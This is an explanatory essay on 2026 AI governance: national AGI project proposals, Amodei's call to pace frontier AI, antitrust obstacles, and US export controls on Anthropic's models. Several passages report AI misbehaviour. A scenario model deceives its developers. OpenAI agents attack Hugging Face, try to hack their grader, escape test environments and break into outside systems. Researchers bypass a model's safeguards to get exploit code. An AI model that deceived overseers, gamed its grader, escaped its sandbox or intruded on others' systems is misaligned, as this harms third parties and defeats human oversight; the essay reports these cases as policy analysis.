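Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government-led AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" agreeing to merge into it. He imagined a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, in which the government wouldn't have to own the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. After the most dangerous period, companies could return to developing civilian products.

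In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a programme, which it compared to the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It listed two specific steps, multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI equipment, which makes suppliers fill the government's orders before all others. Neither step would merge companies. The proposal is closer to the missile programmes of the 1950s, when the government paid several competing contractors at once.

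The most detailed account of a merger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, an American company called OpenBrain discovers that its best model is deceiving its developers. It switches to a safer but weaker model and loses its two-month lead over its Chinese competitor. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplies for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. They sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The merger makes up for the time lost by switching models. *AI 2027* says that it does not recommend the merger or endorse many of its characters' choices.

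OpenBrain is an obvious company to merge the others into, because its American competitors start three to nine months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI were only weeks apart in late 2026, so a real government would have had to choose one company to lead or make close rivals share control.

### The race at home

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that a single project would have less reason to rush, since no other Western developer could overtake it.

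A merged project could also use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because their safety measurements are unclear. In the earlier example, company A couldn't wait that long without losing its lead to company B, which was only two months behind. A project that combined them could wait three months and still be seven months ahead of China. In the formal models, too, having fewer competitors allows for more safety.

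Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for a fatal mistake. If each of five companies independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The real difference between one project and five would be smaller, because companies that use similar methods tend to make similar mistakes.

Hadshar and Davidson still expect only a modest benefit, because teams inside one project might race each other and a government could reduce racing by regulating separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors. A national project therefore has to be better than several well-regulated companies, not just an unregulated race.

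### The race with China

Pooling American compute could speed up American development, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down later. But China could pool its compute too. The following example takes American companies' shares of compute and China's total from *AI 2027*. It assumes that four Chinese companies have equal compute and that each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds three months to its lead.

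| | Largest American project's share of world compute | Largest Chinese project's share | American advantage | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody merges | 20% | 2.5% | 8 times | 9 months |
| Only the United States merges | 50% | 2.5% | 20 times | 13 months |
| Both merge | 50% | 10% | 5 times | 7 months |

If both countries merge their companies, the American lead ends up shorter than it was at the start. The largest American project gets 2.5 times as much compute, but the largest Chinese one gets four times as much. A country gains more from merging if its compute was more divided beforehand. (The example assumes that compute alone determines the lead and that a merged project uses its chips as well as separate companies would.)

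In *AI 2027*, China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026, more than a year before the United States does, so the American merger can't provoke the Chinese one. In reality, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still competing in late 2026. An American merger might therefore give Beijing a reason to merge them.

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably intensify the race with China. They add that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and that China might try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries, which might threaten to sabotage it. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high. Chinese officials would have good reason to treat a programme named after the atomic bomb project as a weapons programme. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's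 national-security language makes the dangerous race he describes more likely.

A longer lead makes the world safer only if the project's leaders are willing to lose it by slowing down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that stopping for safety might be politically harder if the project had been created to beat China. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's oversight committee narrowly votes to slow down, 6 to 4. In the other, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone.

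### Protecting the model from theft

A lead is worth little if the other country can steal the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could resist a full Chinese spying campaign without close help from American intelligence agencies. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies could even lead the government to take over.

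One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew very large, its many employees and buildings could give spies more ways in than several smaller companies would.

The government could also protect separate companies, or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

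### Who would control the project

Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies each have experts who can recognise misconduct at the others and a reason to expose it. Competition also makes them sell good models widely and cheaply. A single project could keep its best models for itself. A few insiders might secretly train those models to obey them, and fewer people outside would have the knowledge to notice. The project would probably also be closer to the president than any competing company could be.

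Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But companies share their technology partly because they have to compete. A monopoly's leaders would share it only while rules made them, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring those rules.

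Aschenbrenner worries more about private power. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and the military chain of command have long restrained the state. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. The danger of private power is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one unsupervised company, but a weaker argument for a merger, because the government could supervise several companies and let them watch one another.

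*AI 2027* shows how much could depend on a few people even with safeguards. After the merger, five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, control OpenBrain. They must all approve changes to the document that sets out how its models should behave, and each can read the others' conversations with the models. The superintelligence they build still gives them what the scenario's summary calls "power over the fate of humanity", and the story ends well because they mostly use that power well.

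Hadshar and Davidson say it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it concentrates power. They say they could be wrong if it is impossible to secure several companies, if regulation fails to stop the companies racing, or if China can't speed up as much as the United States. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a merger.

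Barnett and Scher do think it is much higher, but they also oppose a national project, because they expect such a project to race towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that the government could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous abilities, and that it might find one project easier to halt than several.

### Options short of a merger

The companies could share some of their work or resources without becoming one organisation. Ways of sharing differ in how much they would restrain the domestic race and in what the government would need to make them happen.

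| Arrangement | Effect on the domestic race | Legal power needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint safety research | Little, because companies still decide when to train and release models | None if voluntary; a 1984 law already reduces the antitrust risk of registered joint research |
| Common licensing | Could stop a company from training a much more capable model without approval | An act of Congress |
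| Pooled compute | Depends on how much compute the companies keep | Contracts if voluntary; the Defense Production Act or a new law if compulsory |
| Joint venture | Ends the race in the work that the partners share | Antitrust clearance, and money from Congress if the government pays |
| Full merger | Ends competition between the companies, though teams may still compete | Antitrust clearance if voluntary; probably an act of Congress, with compensation, if compulsory |

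Hadshar and Davidson suggest a small central project that would do only the expensive initial training and the safety tests. It would then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the race in initial training but preserve competition for customers.

They also describe a way to limit a company's lead without merging it with anyone. The law could require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. That would prevent one company from pulling far ahead, but it would also make the domestic race closer and leave more copies of the weights for spies to steal.

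The Defense Production Act is the existing law most likely to be used to make developers pool their resources. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the president can use it to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might end the race between American companies without owning any of them, by taking so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model.

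It isn't clear that courts would let the government force developers into a national project. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's terms of service. It remains unclear how the act could have applied, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The government would also find it easier to take chips than to keep researchers, who can resign.

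### How far Washington has gone

As of early December 2026, the United States had no merged AGI project. The Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025, was a small step towards pooling resources. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national scientific platform. The mission supported 297 projects in its first year. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

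Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. That is less than half a percent of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend that year. The contributors remain separate, competing companies. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's head, Darío Gil, talks about an "Internet of Science". That aim is very different from winning a race to AGI.

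A full national project would also have trouble outspending the companies. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of annual US output at their peak. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion, less than a quarter of what those four companies planned to spend. The government's main contribution would have to be security, legal authority and coordination.

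Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for AGI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Hadshar and Davidson did not change their conclusion when they updated their paper in March 2025.

Forethought has since studied projects shared by several countries, though its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is explicitly unfinished. In a podcast interview published by Forethought, Hadshar discussed a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Under this model, an American-led coalition would run AGI as commercial infrastructure. This might give the United States more partners, but it wouldn't remove the problem of concentrated power. Forethought's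 *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

Aschenbrenner considers a national project inevitable because superintelligence will matter so much to the military. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, which governments mostly buy from private companies. Rising training costs also need not leave only one developer. If training AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market evenly can each train their own and make a $25 billion profit.

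The American debate about government control became less focused on China in 2026. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposed central management and public ownership of AI. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* argued that oligarchs shouldn't control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. A government that nationalised the companies for Ackerman's reasons might slow them down, but it would still have to decide how much of the lead over China to give up.

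## The 2026 proposal to pace frontier AI

A national project would end the domestic race by combining the competitors. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies stay separate and slow down together. Within nine hours, leaders at OpenAI, SpaceX and Google had endorsed the idea. Six days later, four customers of the companies sued, alleging an illegal agreement.

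### What prompted the essay

Employees had raised the subject first, in July, when 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could control. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff from Google and Meta also signed.

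According to the letter, each company and each country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei went further and wrote that the slowdown should begin. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made AI progress drastically faster since about the start of the summer.

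The other was a series of break-ins by OpenAI's own agents. During a test, a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

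He had seen little point in a pause when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. Companies would keep training models under his plan, but take long enough to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

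### Three steps for two races

In the first step, each company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the same access as an employee. These embedded evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training of models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

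Evaluators make it easier for competitors to trust one another. A company is more likely to hold back a model if an independent evaluator can confirm that its rivals are doing the same, though evaluators don't slow either race by themselves.

The second step addresses the domestic race. With their governments' help, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. The third step addresses the international race through agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei expected compliance to be hard to verify.

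He also put a limit on the second step. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

A simple calculation shows how tight that limit is. Suppose American companies are three months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts six months. In that time the Americans make three months' worth of progress, so they gain three months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts a year, but they still gain only three months. On these assumptions, a milder slowdown can last longer but doesn't gain any more time for safety work.

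The year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore depend mostly on slowing Chinese developers too, which is why he also called for tighter export controls. Chinese officials rejected this combination.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

The replies came quickly, but only Sam Altman's included a specific promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through".

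Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was a greater sacrifice than posting on social media, though the company may have had other reasons to wait.

David Sacks spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a slowdown that helped China would do so whether it was required by law or voluntary. The dare makes more sense as a test of sincerity that Sacks expected the companies to fail.

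It was also the wrong test, because a company that slows down alone mainly gives its place to another American company. Amodei's plan depended on several American companies slowing down together, which raised a legal problem.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause looks very much like this kind of agreement, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

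The previous November, Felstead had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust cases could deter even joint safety tests. A pause carries more antitrust risk than a joint test, and how much more depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and developers of similar models also stop until somebody finds a fix. The last row of the table shows an alternative to any such scheme.

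| Arrangement | Effect on the domestic race | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Small, because rivals can continue | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger pauses | Could slow everyone who signs | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
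| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | Could slow everyone who signs | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| Congress requires a pause | Slows every developer the law covers | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

For a pause to work, companies would need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, a way to check compliance and consequences for cheating. These same features would help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

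Courts may not accept safety as an excuse, even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

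### Who wants an exemption

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government wouldn't have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

The companies' later request appears to have been larger. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in product improvements, which is very different from discussing safety tests. As the headline suggests, the administration thought the companies were protecting themselves from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who leads one of the two federal antitrust agencies, also doubted their sincerity. Senator Josh Hawley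 said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". They still wanted safety talks, and proposed a way to structure them until Washington offers real leadership. Their position is most convincing where companies can already cooperate legally. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest. If so, an exemption would mainly add permission to restrict competition.

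Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and that other social goals could follow. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so their answers don't measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

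A waiver could still be useful for the second step of Amodei's plan, but it would bind only the companies that chose to join. A developer that stayed out could use the delay to catch up. An act of Congress would remove this weakness, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Europe offers less help because, as Constantin notes, the European Union stopped granting exemptions to individual agreements in 2004.

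### The customers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The case is called Buist v. Anthropic, and the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

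The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed, mostly on September 12, to slow down, and that this will make their own subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the employees' letter from July as an early sign of coordination. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for rules or for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all", but says this will happen if private agreements between powerful companies control safety.

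The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to prove that there was an agreement. Three executives publicly praised a fourth's essay, but only one of them made a specific promise, to admit evaluators. Nobody named a speed or a date. But competitors can break the law without signing a contract, and private messages might show more than the public posts. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the products improved more slowly than they would have without an agreement, which is difficult when the defendants keep releasing better ones.

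Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that by October 3 the court had not allowed the case to proceed on behalf of other subscribers. The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because it shows how quickly a public statement about pacing can be used as evidence.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers a version of pacing in which a company would use less compute for research but continue to sell its models. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks only whether it would damage national security. Parrack argues that the American lead should be measured in compute rather than in months, although a lead of only a few months wouldn't allow much time for pacing. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage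 that would take China years to match.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The second number is smaller because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the compute doesn't double the speed. These figures are close to a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 is 1.87). Using that rule, we can work out what a slowdown would cost:

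| Situation | American research compute compared with Chinese | American research speed compared with Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both companies at full speed | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| American company uses 57 percent of its research compute | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| American company uses 29 percent | equal | equal |
| Both at full speed, after Chinese compute doubles | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
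| Both at full speed, after Chinese compute triples | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

If this is right, an American company could put more than two-thirds of its research compute into safety, security or serving customers and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart. The lead wouldn't shrink, so the three-month limit in the earlier calculation wouldn't apply.

Chinese developers have narrowed the gap over the past few years despite having far less compute, which doesn't fit this picture well. Parrack would probably reply with the plausible but unproven prediction that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company with more chips can then run more AI researchers.

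Parrack makes two further arguments that don't depend on the conversion from compute to speed. The first is that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and took over a German wiki to use as a message board, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. The second is that pacing would give companies time to protect their models from theft, though they would still have to use the time for that.

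The compute advantage would also matter after the models were built. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each country uses half a unit for research. China has half a unit left to run AI for its businesses and army, while the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes that American companies share their research. If four competing companies each used half a unit for their own research, the United States would still have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China.

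Parrack considers three objections, and the same figures help to test them.

**China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, any American company with more than a ninth of the US total has more than all of China. If five American companies split the US total equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that pooled all of China's compute. The American advantage in research speed would fall from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.3, leaving much less room to slow down.

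**A more serious problem is that export controls might fail.** Most of the speed advantage disappears if China's compute triples, as the last two rows of the table show. American companies could respond by returning to full speed, since they would still have their chips under a limit on research spending. But they would have to notice the growth in China's compute in time, and smuggled or rented chips are hard to count.

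**China might pull ahead by accident.** At 1.9 times the speed, an American company that had fallen a month behind would catch up in just over a month. But Parrack's estimate assumes the companies' models are equally capable. If China's models were better at AI research, the American company would be running worse researchers on its extra chips. The faster AI improves itself, the less safe it is to assume that a lost lead can be recovered.

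The argument that a slowdown would be a gift to China is therefore stronger if one expects rapid AI self-improvement and weak export controls. It is weaker as a reason to oppose even a small cut in research spending while the compute ratio is near 9 to 1. Sacks warned that adversaries would catch up, but he didn't say how much American companies would have to slow down before that happened.

### Doubts about motives, and about the race itself

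In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but not that the industry should supervise itself. He pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. A bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish it, whereas METR cannot punish Anthropic.

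The right to publish gives the evaluators some influence, since bad findings could drive away Anthropic's customers and staff. But Karpf's objection is a good argument against relying on a voluntary arrangement, because a company that dislikes its evaluators' findings could end their access. The objection is weaker against Amodei's whole plan, which also asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators. Noah (2026) took a similar view in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that AI needs regulation but Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

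Other critics, including Bauschard, Arbel and Tokson, object to the race narrative itself. Amodei accepts much more of it than they do, since he thinks the size of the American lead should determine how far democracies may slow down. If a short lead matters less than he believes, democracies could slow down further than he proposes.

### From a waiver to a law

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from asking for permission to proposing legislation. He wanted a federal law based on five principles:

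1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must also pace the frontier more generally.

The first two resemble what California and Illinois already require. The fourth and fifth would go much further, because no American law yet limits how fast a company may improve its models. Such a law would also solve the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. Amodei still opposed a complete halt because he considered it neither possible nor desirable.

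He also opposed broad preemption of state laws. A federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", he wrote, and states should be free to go further in most areas. He said that obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm caused by carelessness. These positions would leave Anthropic exposed to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which is evidence against the view that the proposal is only an attempt to protect the company. However, a rich company can bear those costs more easily than a small one.

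Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points and would allow only very narrow federal preemption of frontier safety laws, but was more open to preemption on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels. Mowshowitz also endorsed Amodei's answer to the China argument: the United States has other ways to restrain China, must balance concern about China against safety, and is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz and Amodei both supported the three export-control bills in the annual defence bill.

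Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's broader strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this race, a successful company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, but he thinks a leading company has more influence. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even its own practices are "woefully inadequate".

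### What the companies did next

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time of the November essay. Amodei added that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and went public later that month.

OpenAI stopped more often, though not because of an agreement. Fortune reported on September 26 that the company was pausing training for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. It resumed releasing models that autumn, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Intelligence Index in November.

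Google showed the least sign of slowing down. After Hassabis endorsed the essay, it released four models in seven weeks, and one of them briefly took first place. Musk had agreed with Amodei but promised nothing more.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of pacing. A company could finish a model, spend an extra month making it safe and still release it soon after its last one, particularly if AI is speeding up the work. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast". But outsiders can't tell whether a company has held back in this way, and embedded evaluators are supposed to solve that problem.

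The American lead didn't visibly shrink, and on the Intelligence Index it grew between October and November. This doesn't show that American companies could pace themselves without reducing that lead, because the leading companies had given little public sign of doing so.

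## What the US government did to its own companies in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two strongest models off the market for 18 days, then persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. In September, after Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace, President Trump replied that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. Six companies then signed a voluntary safety accord, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

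### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before it let any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that night.

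Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's complaint that the company had handled the problem recklessly.

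Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. When it gave the same tasks to older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. If the tests were accurate, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners couldn't keep these particular abilities from China, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, already had them. The government may still have feared that somebody would extend the trick to unlock the much stronger hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

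Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. There is no sign that Amazon reported the flaw to hurt Anthropic, and it later helped Anthropic review the evidence. But if a company can get a competitor's product taken off the market within days by reporting a flaw, companies have a new way to compete.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this rule to restrict foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

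It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Customers abroad send the model questions and get answers, but never receive the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

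The government's best reply is that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by distilling its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. The rules restrict giving foreigners in the United States the source code that programmers write, but not the machine-readable version, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. So the possibility of copying has not been enough to make something an export.

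One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global reported.

The government justified restricting an American company by pointing to the same foreign rivals that officials had spent the previous year citing as a reason not to impose such restrictions.

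### The request to OpenAI and the terms of return

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

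The White House then cleared a general release for July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The limited release had lasted 13 days, and OpenAI had planned to have people spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the full launch.

The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

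Lutnick listed three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

He reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he didn't define a breach or give the company any right to a hearing or an appeal.

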